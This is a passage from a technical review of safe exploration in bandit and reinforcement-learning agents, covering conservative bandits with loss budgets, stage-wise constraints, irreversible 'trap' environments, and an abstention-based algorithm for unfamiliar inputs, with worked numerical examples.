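All these bonuses require some idea of how noisy the payoffs are. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) shows by example that estimating the range of payoffs from the data alone can be worse than a bad guess. One arm always pays 1. The other pays, say, 200 in one trial out of a hundred and nothing otherwise, so its mean is 2. An optimistic agent might cap its best case for each arm at the highest payoff it has seen from that arm. In 99 runs out of 100, the first trial of the second arm pays nothing, so the arm's best case is zero and the agent never tries it again. Multiplying the exploration term doesn't help, because the best case is still capped at zero.

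Gupta and colleagues' solution is forced exploration. In round t, the agent tries any arm that has had fewer than g(t) trials, where g grows slightly faster than log t, and otherwise it follows its scores. With two arms, normal payoffs and a suitable g, the probability of losing a fixed fraction of the horizon is approximately

e^(−g(T)Δ²/2σ²).

This is roughly the probability that the better arm looks no better than the worse one after g(T) trials. No rule with the same limit on expected regret in all such problems can improve on the exponent. If g(T) is half of (log T)², it is about 42 for 10,000 rounds. The formula then gives a probability of less than one in a billion when the gap equals the standard deviation of the noise, but about 1 in 200 when the gap is half as large.

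They also compared several such rules on six problems, with 1,024 runs of 10,000 rounds each. More forced exploration made bad runs rarer and lowered average regret on the harder problems, but it raised regret on the easier ones. A designer who looked only at typical runs would have chosen one rival rule, which had the lowest median regret in four of the six problems but a much higher mean than the others.

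### When each danger dominates

Exploration causes a small loss in almost every run, while getting stuck on the worse arm causes a large loss in only a few runs. The comparison is easy to calculate for an agent that tries each of two arms a fixed number of times and then keeps the one with the higher average. The gap between the arms is again 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Trials of each arm | Loss from testing | Chance of keeping the worse arm | Expected later loss, 100 rounds | Expected later loss, 10,000 rounds |
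|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 21% | 10 | 1,072 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.7% | 1.7 | 283 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.6% | 0 | 31 |

Cutting exploration lowers losses in a short run but makes large losses more likely in a long one. Over 100 rounds, going from 50 trials to 20 lowers the total loss from about 25 to 12. Over 10,000 rounds, the same cut raises it from 56 to 293 and makes a run in which the agent loses nearly 5,000 about nine times as likely.

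Too little exploration is therefore the main danger when the run is long, a single trial can lose only a little, and payoffs are noisy compared with the gap between the arms, or when the designer may have underestimated the noise. Too much exploration is the main danger when few rounds remain, when there are many unpromising arms to test, or when a single trial can lose more than a later discovery could make up for. The theorems about regret tails don't reveal that last danger, because they hold the gaps between arms fixed as the run gets longer, so the loss from one trial affects only the constants.

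### Risky arms and risky runs

Another response to rare large losses is to change what counts as the best arm. Two criteria are common. The mean-variance criterion scores an arm by

mean − ρ × variance,

where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff in the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 100% it is the ordinary mean.

Suppose arm A pays 10 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, while arm B always pays 5.

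| | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.05 × variance | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 7 | 81 | 2.95 | −20 |
| Arm B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A has the higher mean, but the ranking depends on how cautious the designer is. B is better on the mean-variance criterion when ρ is above 0.025, and on CVaR when α is below 60%.

The two criteria can also disagree, because unusually high rewards increase variance just as unusually low ones do. An arm that gives a reward of 5 nine times out of ten and 35 otherwise never does worse than B, yet with ρ = 0.05 its mean-variance score is only 3.95. Its CVaR at 10% is 5, the same as B's. CVaR is usually the better choice for someone worried about harm.

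Neither criterion by itself limits what the agent loses while it learns, since the agent doesn't know an arm's variance or CVaR at the start. It can discover that A is dangerous only by using A until the bad outcome occurs, and each such outcome leaves it 25 worse off than B would have. If it tries A ten times, there is a 35% chance that it sees only payoffs of 10, in which case A looks better than B by every criterion. Learning about rare outcomes takes many trials, so a criterion that depends on them can require more exploration of dangerous arms than the mean does. Optimism adds to the problem if the agent assumes that the worst outcomes of an arm it has rarely tried are mild.

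These criteria also describe the risk in a single payoff, not the risk in a whole run, which the regret tail describes. An agent with the right criterion may still spend a run on the wrong arm after an unlucky start. Fan and Glynn leave the fragility of risk-averse algorithms for later work.

A designer can instead apply CVaR to the total regret of a run. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, if the tail were exactly 1/x, regret would average about 490 in the worst 1% of runs, compared with 37 across all runs. Minimizing the average for the worst runs would target losses made during learning, but the agent could still do worse than an existing treatment for as long as that helped reduce this average. Preventing this would require a limit on losses relative to a trusted policy.

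## How can an agent's losses be kept within a budget?

Suppose a company earns steady revenue from its website and wants a learning agent to look for better pages, but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of that revenue at any point. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use this example to introduce a bandit problem with a limit on losses. One arm is the baseline, in this case the current page, and its mean payoff is μ₀. The designer chooses α, the fraction of the baseline's payoff that the agent may give up. If m(t) is again the mean payoff of the arm chosen in round t, the total after every round must satisfy

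m(1) + m(2) + … + m(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Because the limit applies after every round, the agent can't take a large early loss and make up for it later. It can build up a surplus first and then use it to cover losses from trials. Wu and colleagues call this surplus the budget.

In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for each arm's mean payoff and proposes the arm with the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB would.
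2. It works out what the budget would be after that choice, valuing every trial of a new arm, past or proposed, at the lower end of the arm's interval.
3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The agent is therefore optimistic when it chooses an arm to try, but pessimistic when it checks whether the budget allows the trial. The budget always allows the baseline, and each play of it adds αμ₀. The agent also recalculates the whole budget in every round, so earlier trials of a new arm count for more when the evidence for that arm improves.

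The agent stays within the limit as long as every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean. The designer can set the probability of this at, say, 99%. In the other 1% of runs, the theorem does not bound the shortfall.

### Nine baseline rounds for one trial

Suppose the baseline's mean payoff is 0.5, α is 0.1, and no arm's mean payoff is below 0. The required total rises by 0.45 per round. A baseline round contributes 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested arm might contribute nothing, so a trial may use up 0.45. Nine baseline rounds therefore add 0.45, enough for one trial. After those ten rounds, the total is at least 4.5, which is the required total.

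If a trial could lose 100, the agent would need a budget of 100.45, which takes 2,009 baseline rounds to build up. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the worst case. Wu and colleagues assume that mean payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and their algorithm replaces any negative lower estimate with 0. If an arm's mean is really −100, the agent will still try it after nine baseline rounds, and the total will drop to −95.5. If the designer can't name a worst case, no number of baseline rounds is enough to guarantee that the first trial stays within the budget.

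A loss budget delays a trial until the agent has saved enough to cover the possible loss, but it doesn't ensure that the trial is a good bet. For a 10% chance of gaining 1 per round, an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would risk losing at most 11.1. An optimistic agent with a loss budget will risk losing 100 as soon as its budget allows.

The limit also applies to mean payoffs, so bad luck can push the company's actual revenue below 90% of what the baseline would have earned. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) places the limit on the payoffs actually received. If the baseline's payoff is always the same known amount and no payoff is below 0, an agent can enforce this limit by adding up its actual payoffs and assuming the next one will be 0. Wu and colleagues use this method in a version of the problem where an adversary sets the payoffs. The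 extra regret in their bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

### The price of a smaller α

The simplest way to respect the limit is to play the baseline until the budget covers everything a standard learning algorithm could lose in the rest of the run. If that is 400, the agent in the example needs 8,000 baseline rounds before it tries anything new. Conservative UCB does better because it starts experimenting as soon as it can afford a single trial. With K new arms and n rounds, its regret is at most of the order of

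√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the limit.

An example with one new arm shows how large this drawback can be. Suppose the baseline's mean is 0.5, the new arm's mean is 0.6, the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and the designer wants 99% confidence. If the new arm's average stays close to its true mean, ordinary UCB never uses the baseline. Conservative UCB has to keep returning to the baseline until the data show that the new arm is good enough. The table gives approximate results using the paper's simplest confidence intervals.

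| α | Baseline rounds before the agent uses only the new arm | Reward lost in those rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 550 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

Halving α more than doubles the loss, because the agent adds half as much to its budget in each baseline round and also has to meet a higher standard. The theorem's limit on regret is much looser. For α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 7,700, although an agent that always followed the baseline would lose only 1,000.

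If the baseline is the best arm, the limit adds no regret, because rounds spent on the baseline lose nothing. A very small α therefore adds a lot of regret mainly when the baseline is mediocre, which is also when learning is most useful.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on α. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a long enough run, any algorithm that respects the limit has an expected regret of at least

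K/(51.5 × αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2, whichever is larger,

for some set of mean payoffs. Conservative UCB is thus within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case. The result holds even if the agent has to meet the limit only at the end of the run. Relaxing the limit in this way can still help in practice, because the agent can explore early. In the paper's simulations, a rival algorithm with a limit only on the final total had very low average regret, but it broke the limit in the early rounds.

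So far we have assumed that the agent knows the baseline's mean payoff, which is reasonable for a page that a company has used for years. If the agent has to estimate it, Wu and colleagues' bound on regret is only slightly higher. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) points out that an agent can be too cautious if it estimates the two options separately. Suppose a new page always earns 0.02 more than the old one, but because of seasonal demand the old page's mean could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A test that estimates each page separately compares the new page's worst case, 0.42, with 0.54, which is 90% of the old page's best case. It therefore rejects the new page, even though that page is certain to be better. Cheng's method bounds the difference between the options instead, and in experiments the agent fell back on the baseline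 much less often.

### A limit on every step

A limit on the running total lets the agent concentrate its losses. In the example, playing the baseline for 900 rounds builds up an allowance of 45, enough for 100 trials in a row with zero payoff. This may not matter to a company that cares only about total revenue, but if each round is a different patient, those 100 patients bear the entire loss. A stage-wise constraint instead applies the limit to each round, so every choice must have a mean payoff of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's.

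When the arms are unrelated, a stage-wise constraint can prevent learning altogether. An untested arm might yield less than 0.45, so the agent isn't allowed to try it and can't find out what it yields. A surplus from earlier rounds doesn't help, because it doesn't carry over.

Research on stage-wise constraints has therefore concentrated on linear bandits, where the agent can learn about one action by taking another. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) limits the running total of losses in this setting, and *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) limits the loss in each round. In the stage-wise version, the agent knows the baseline's expected payoff in advance.

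Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, show how an agent can start learning under such a limit. It blends the baseline action with a small step in a random direction:

action = (1 − ρ) × (baseline action) + ρ × (random step).

If the baseline pays r and a full random step can't pay less than −S, the largest safe share for the random step is

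ρ = αr/(S + r).

With r = 0.5, α = 0.1 and S = 1, ρ is 1/30, and even the worst blend yields 0.45. If a full step could lose 100, ρ would be 1/2,010. That is as much experimentation as one trial after 2,009 baseline rounds, but spread evenly over all the rounds. Here too, the designer has to know the worst case to set ρ.

Blending works only for actions that come in degrees. A doctor can change a dose by 3% but cannot perform 3% of an operation. Operating on a random 3% of patients might keep the expected loss within the limit, but it would not protect the patients who are selected.

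Once the agent has enough data in every direction, it lists the actions that meet the limit even on a pessimistic estimate and takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the cautious rounds add little to regret over a long run. In their simulations of networks of cooperating agents, expected payoffs never fell below the limit. A smaller α prolonged the cautious phase and raised regret. The simulated problems were easy, however, with only two unknown quantities and very little noise.

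In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath (2026) drop the pessimistic check after a cautious first phase and have the agent take whichever action has the highest estimated payoff. The payoff of that action falls short of the best action's by at most the sum of the errors in the two estimates. If the baseline's payoff is 0.5 and it is the best action, errors of up to 0.025 in each estimate keep the agent within a 10% limit. Agents working on several related tasks can reach this accuracy sooner by pooling their data. However, the proof treats the features of the actions as random draws from a normal distribution, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive after the first phase, when the agent chooses its actions deliberately.

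A designer can also add up violations without letting good rounds cancel bad ones. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) does this with a fixed limit on a cost, such as a safety cost, instead of comparing the agent with a baseline. Suppose the expected cost alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the limit for 1,000 rounds. If rounds below the limit offset those above it, the running total is never more than 0.1 over, although half the rounds break the limit. The paper adds up only the excesses, which gives 50.

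One algorithm does not let rounds below the loss limit offset rounds above it. In each round, it gives losses just enough weight to bring the estimated loss down to the limit. For a finite set of candidate models, the total excess grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero, but early rounds can still exceed the limit. In simulations where the algorithm chose among controllers for a quadrotor drone and a building, total violations were 6 to 9 times lower than under methods that allow such offsetting.

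### When users only compare options

Checking a budget is harder when the agent never sees a numerical payoff. In a dueling bandit, the agent shows a user two items in each round and learns only which one the user prefers. Developers use the same kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, add a baseline to this problem. They score each item by its probability of beating the best item, so the best item scores 0.5. The score of the better item shown in each round, summed over all rounds so far, must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

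The usual budget test fails here because comparisons reveal only differences between items. A user who always prefers the first item to the second might love both or hate both. An agent that needs a lower limit on how good its items are in absolute terms may therefore never get one, however much data it collects. Deb and colleagues prove that an unmodified test from linear bandits can let regret grow in proportion to time, even if the agent knows exactly how good the baseline is.

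Their test instead uses c, the largest plausible gap in quality between the displayed pair and the best item. The better item in the pair is then guaranteed to score at least 0.5 − c/4. Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 and α is 0.05, so the requirement is 0.38 per round. Each round that falls back on the baseline adds at least 0.02 to the budget. A pair with c = 0.8 is guaranteed to score only 0.3 and could use up 0.08 of the budget, so four fallback rounds are enough to cover it.

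The fallback also needs to change, because when the baseline is shown against itself, the user's choice is random and the agent learns nothing. Only the better item in each pair counts towards the limit, so the agent can instead show the baseline next to whichever promising item will be most informative. It then keeps learning while it builds up its loss budget. The user always sees at least one item as good as the baseline, but the other may be poor.

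Deb and colleagues compared two conservative algorithms with their unconstrained versions in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with 50 runs for each setting. Quality was a weighted sum of ten features in the linear test and one of 64 more complicated functions in the nonlinear test. The safety ratio is the running total for the better displayed item divided by the baseline's total.

| | Linear test | Nonlinear test |
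|---|---|---|
| Lowest ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio without the limit | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio with the limit | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Rounds below the limit for the unconstrained learner | about the first 100 | about the first 190 |
| Regret with the limit ÷ regret without it | 1.39 | 2.69 |

Always selecting the baseline led to about 3.5 times the regret of the conservative algorithm in the linear test and 2.5 times in the nonlinear one. The limit added the most regret when α was small. In the nonlinear test, the conservative algorithm did as well as or better than the unconstrained one when α was 0.05 or more.

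The theorems do not cover the algorithms as tested. Deb and colleagues tuned how cautious each algorithm was, and in the linear test the conservative algorithm's confidence intervals were only 5% as wide as the proof requires. They acknowledge that the safety seen in the experiments is an empirical result. The ratios are also averages over the 50 runs, so the table could hide a single run that fell below the limit. A stage-wise version, in which every displayed pair must meet the baseline's standard, remains an open problem.

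### A nearly fixed loss instead of a percentage

A percentage limit permits larger losses the longer the agent runs. A designer might prefer to cap the total loss relative to the baseline at a fixed amount. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, that comes close to this for agents that see the payoff of every option after each round, including those they didn't choose. Investors are in this position because the returns on all listed stocks are public. The algorithm's expected loss relative to the baseline after T rounds is at most on the order of (log T)², which is constant apart from logarithmic factors.

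COMPASS-Hedge divides its weight between the baseline and Hedge, a standard learning rule that favours options with good past results. It starts with little weight on Hedge and sets a limit, R, on how far Hedge may fall behind the best single option. If the baseline falls more than 2R behind that option while Hedge stays within R, Hedge has beaten the baseline by more than R, so the agent doubles the weight on Hedge and begins a new phase. If Hedge falls more than R behind, the agent raises R and returns to a small weight on Hedge.

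Gains from earlier phases offset a growing share of what the agent can lose in each new phase. In the fifth phase, the agent can lose at most 16 relative to the baseline, but it gained at least 7 in the first four, so it is never more than 9 behind. In the tenth, it can lose at most 512 but has gained at least 493, so it is never more than 19 behind. The total stays small because the number of phases and the number of times the agent raises the allowance both grow only logarithmically.

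Hu and colleagues also tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with an S&P 500 index fund as the safety benchmark. The algorithm stayed close to the fund and also closely tracked Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight, while two versions of Hedge without a baseline fell well behind both. The experiment illustrates the method but is only a weak test of it, because the data cover one period in which a single stock did exceptionally well.

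Hu and colleagues object that conservative bandits allow losses that grow in proportion to time. With a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the limit alone would permit a shortfall of 50,000 over a million rounds. They are right about the limit, but Conservative UCB also has a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Its loss relative to the baseline can't exceed its regret, because the best arm is at least as good as the baseline. Suppose the only new arm has a mean of 0.4. With the confidence intervals used earlier, the agent stops trying it after about 6,200 trials, having lost about 620. The percentage limit matters mainly at the start, when the agent has little data and the regret bound is too loose to give useful protection.

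An agent that sees only the payoff of the arm it chose generally can't keep its losses within a fixed cap. Suppose it may lose at most 10 relative to the baseline, on average, over a run of any length. It can try an arm that is 0.05 worse than the baseline no more than 200 times on average. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the agent can't reliably distinguish that arm from one that is 0.05 better than the baseline in 200 trials. It will therefore sometimes abandon a better arm for good and miss the extra 0.05 in every later round. An agent that sees all payoffs avoids this problem because it can evaluate an arm without choosing it.

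Wu and colleagues' lower bound leads to the same conclusion. Capping the total loss at C over n rounds amounts to setting α = C/(μ₀n). The bound then becomes Kn/(51.5 × C), which grows in proportion to n.

An exception arises when the baseline is random and has a positive probability of using each arm. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, study agents that choose a set of arms in each round, such as the roads that make up a route, and see only those arms' payoffs. Under this condition, their algorithm, DUET, keeps the expected loss relative to the baseline to the order of log T. The baseline doesn't have to use every combination of arms, so the best route can be one that it never takes. They also show that without this condition, keeping the loss that low can force regret of the order of T/log T relative to the best choice.

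A hospital that always gives the standard treatment does not meet the condition, but one that already gives each alternative to 1% of patients does. DUET's guarantee does not limit any recoveries lost among those patients, because those losses count as part of the baseline's own performance.

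## Can an agent learn when one mistake cannot be undone?

A loss budget can't protect anyone if the possible loss from one trial has no limit, or if the loss continues for as long as the agent operates.

Bandit models leave out lasting damage, so researchers model it with a Markov decision process, in which each action can change the agent's state and therefore the rewards available later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions and knows nothing about either. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to 0, and the agent cannot undo its choice.

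Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability q. Over T rounds, its expected regret is (1 − q)T if the first action leads to Heaven and qT if the second one does. The larger of these is at least T/2. A coin toss achieves T/2, and no algorithm can guarantee less, because the only choice that matters comes before the agent has any data. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a version with unbounded rewards, where guessing gives no bound on expected regret. If the two actions pay M and −M, a coin toss has an expected regret of M in the first round alone, and M can be any size.

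An agent can face this problem even if it is only trying to keep its current reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per round. One action keeps it there, and the other sends it permanently to a state with a reward of 0, which Kosoy calls a trap. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it risks the trap whichever one it takes.

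A good prior would help. An agent that is 99% sure which action leads to Heaven has an expected regret of only 0.01T by its own beliefs. But that knowledge must have come from somewhere other than trying the actions.

### What researchers assume instead

Every positive result about learning in such environments adds an assumption that rules out the pure Heaven or Hell problem.

| Assumption | Why the agent can then learn | Where it is doubtful |
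|---|---|---|
| The agent can recover from any error, because losses are bounded, someone resets it, or every state has a way back | Later rewards can make up for a bad trial | Surgery, driving |
| Regret counts only what the agent could still achieve from its current position | A past disaster adds no further regret | Wherever the disaster itself matters |
| The agent knows a safe policy or the exact safety limits | It never has to test a dangerous action | Environments that nobody has mapped |
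| A mentor can answer the agent's questions | The answer replaces the trial | Many agents and few mentors |
| Rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar | Mild cases give warning of severe ones | Sudden failures |

Plaut and colleagues point out that if regret is measured from the current position, an agent in Hell counts as successful, since all actions there are equally bad and it is always making the best available choice. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to meet this standard in a broad range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

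An agent does not always need to know every dangerous action in advance. Liaw and Plaut observe that conservative bandit algorithms can explore aggressively some of the time, because the baseline performs better than the limit requires and the loss from any one trial is bounded. Markov decision processes usually require stronger assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes results for agents that receive no outside help, but these agents must know a strictly safe policy, observe the safety costs and return periodically to their starting state.

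### An agent that has to try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward eventually gets as close as possible to the best it could achieve from its situation at that time, so past disasters do not count against it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) nevertheless prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to meet this standard in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy.

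Suppose the agent enters a certain room fifty times and then never again. In a second world, identical except that the fifty-first visit leads to the highest possible reward forever, the agent would see the same things and so would also stop after fifty visits. It would then fall permanently short of the reward it could get there. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can't give up on the room after fifty visits or any other number. If each visit has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a hundred visits is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving five hundred is less than 1%.

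The theorem has three conditions:

- The guarantee must cover every computable environment, including strange ones like the second world.
- In the real environment, the agent's rewards must not approach the maximum permanently. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. (An agent already in Heaven would have no reason to look further.)
- The agent must keep getting recognizable opportunities for destruction, each of which would succeed with at least some fixed probability if it followed a certain plan for a fixed number of steps.

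If the opportunities stop, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that a person or an autopilot that had lost every means of destroying itself would have lost many ordinary abilities too. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had such means. It doesn't suit a robot in a well-fenced workshop either, so the theorem does not rule out harmless exploration where someone has already removed the dangers. The theorem also sets no time limit on the destruction, which could come long after a deployment has ended.

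The version of Thompson sampling discussed earlier, which follows each drawn world for a stretch of rounds, is asymptotically optimal in a weaker sense. Its shortfall has to vanish only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this weaker standard, so the result applies to this method too. The theorem requires that the dangerous opportunities keep arising in a positive fraction of rounds.

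They also tested Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents in a simulated grid of 100 cells. About a fifth of the cells contained traps, which gave a reward of −30 in every round after an agent entered. Reward dispensers gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. The agents' prior included traps and made them as likely as any other type of cell, but all three agents still explored until they fell into traps. Thompson sampling acts as if a randomly sampled map were correct, so it will walk into a trap that the map shows as an empty cell. An agent that left exploration to a mentor who avoided traps did better than all three.

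### What happens if the agent gives up the guarantee

The theorem does not show that every curious agent will come to harm. AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. It may stop exploring before it finds the best option, as a discounting agent may in a bandit problem.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always pays 0.5. The second has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. Trying the second action once at the start raises the discounted average reward from 0.50 to 0.59. But if the agent tries it at round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay drops to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stay with the first action. This will be a mistake if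 the second action starts to pay at round 200. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying the second action to avoid such a mistake, even though a Bayes-optimal agent can stop.

Neither action in this example is dangerous, and the agent stops because further trials aren't worth the lost reward. A Bayes-optimal agent will also avoid a deadly action if its prior assigns the danger a high enough probability, but it will take the action if that probability is negligible. Giving up asymptotic optimality therefore makes safe behavior possible but doesn't guarantee it.

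A designer can also restrict the guarantee to a smaller class of environments. The proof relies on worlds where an action that has failed fifty times brings endless reward on the next attempt. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tested the idea, even though he couldn't rule it out and might have been missing a great deal. If the designer excludes such worlds, the theorem no longer applies, but the designer then has to specify which worlds the agent may ignore.

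### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each round, it receives an input, such as a patient's record, described by n numbers. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit by following a policy it learned in training. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward if it commits and learns nothing if it abstains.

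The origin, where all n numbers are zero, stands for a completely familiar input, and committing there has a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin, written ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward r(x) for committing can't change faster than a known rate L:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖.

Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. Since the reward at the origin is above zero, r(x) is always greater than −L‖x‖. With L = 2, the agent can't lose more than 6 on an input at distance 3 from the origin. No single number limits the loss for all inputs, but the agent can calculate a limit for each input it receives.

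An agent that ignores this information can do infinitely badly in one round. Suppose the true reward is r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖ and the agent commits in the first round whatever the input is. Abstaining would have paid 0, so

first-round regret ≥ 0 − (1 − L‖x‖) = L‖x‖ − 1,

expected regret ≥ L × (average distance) − 1.

If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. UCB1 can have this problem because it must try every arm once.

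The average distance can be infinite even though every input is at a finite distance. This happens with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its tail falls like 1/x, as the regret tail of an optimized bandit algorithm does, but no horizon cuts it off, so the average is infinite. With normally distributed inputs, the average is finite, and so is the expected loss from one blind commitment. The theorem therefore applies only where extremely unfamiliar inputs are fairly common.

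Even a cautious agent can't always keep its regret low. Suppose a run lasts T rounds and every input is at distance T. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it gives 1 − LT. The agent can't tell the two apart until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses LT − 1 in the second world, and if it never does, it misses a total reward of T in the first. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once could lose 999 and never committing could lose 1,000. So whatever the agent does, its expected regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, because the agent has no nearby inputs on which to test its policy without risking a large loss.

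### Exploring near the familiar

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T. It divides this region into cubes, called bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). For each input, the agent does the following:

1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, it abstains.
2. If the input lies inside, it looks up how often it has committed in that bin, k, and the average reward it received, a. It abstains if a + γ(k) + L√n × w < 0.
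3. Otherwise it commits and adds the result to the bin's record.

The term γ(k) allows for bad luck, like the bonus in UCB. It is infinite when k is zero, so the agent always commits on the first input it meets in each bin. The last term allows for differences within a bin, since √n × w is the distance between the bin's opposite corners. If the sum is below zero, the agent has strong evidence that every input in the bin is harmful, and it never commits there again.

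The algorithm is therefore optimistic inside the trusted region and pessimistic outside it.

Suppose inputs are one-dimensional, T is 10,000, L is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true reward is 1 − ‖x‖. The trusted region extends 9.2 in each direction and contains about 400 bins. No commitment can lose more than about 9.3. The table shows how many commitments the agent needs before it gives up on a bin, assuming the bin's average matches its true mean and using the standard constant for normal noise.

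| Distance of the bin | True reward | Commitments before abstaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | −1 | 83 | 83 |

The agent recognizes very harmful bins quickly and loses more in mildly harmful ones. With Cauchy inputs, a bin at distance 2 receives only about 30 of the 10,000 inputs, so the agent keeps committing there for the whole run. In a run of 500,000 rounds, the bins are narrower, but each bin at that distance receives about 400 inputs, and the agent stops committing there after about 110 commitments.

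### Why learning slows down with more dimensions

Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first part covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers rewards that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the total grows more slowly than T, so regret per round eventually approaches zero.

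This can take an extremely long time if inputs have many dimensions. To halve its regret per round, the agent needs bins half as wide, which means 2ⁿ times as many bins if inputs have n dimensions. It also has to estimate each bin's reward twice as precisely, which takes four times as much data per bin. It therefore needs 2ⁿ⁺² times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions (n) | Growth of regret inside the trusted region | Increase in rounds needed to halve regret per round |
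|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.67 | 8 times |
| 2 | T^0.75 | 16 times |
| 5 | T^0.86 | 128 times |
| 10 | T^0.92 | 4,096 times |

With five dimensions and 10,000 rounds, the trusted region contains about 250 million bins. Unless the inputs cluster tightly, most will fall in bins where the agent has no record, and it will commit without evidence. The algorithm then does little more than check whether the input is within a distance of ln T. A patient's chart or a camera image has far more than five dimensions, so a practical version would need a much shorter description of each input that still captured what makes it dangerous.

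The second part of the bound depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When inputs are normally distributed with variance 5, fewer than one in 10,000 falls outside the trusted region in a run of 10,000 rounds. With Cauchy inputs, about 7% do, and nearly 5% still do in a run of 500,000 rounds.

Liaw and Plaut tested normal and Cauchy input distributions in one dimension, with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs for each setting. When the reward for committing was always 1, a standard UCB rule and the cautious algorithm both did well. When the reward was 1 − ‖x‖, both still did well with normal inputs, because extreme inputs were so rare. With Cauchy inputs, UCB did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. They did not test another risk-sensitive algorithm because they found none that fitted the problem. They present the simulations as illustrations and leave rigorous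 testing to others.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The algorithm must be given the smoothness constant L, the noise level and the length of the run. Restarting with a doubled horizon, a standard technique, removes the need to know the length in advance, but L is harder to find. Measuring how fast rewards can fall would require testing some of the inputs the agent is supposed to avoid. A reward that falls suddenly has no such constant. For example, a drug may be harmless at every dose up to a threshold and fatal just above it.

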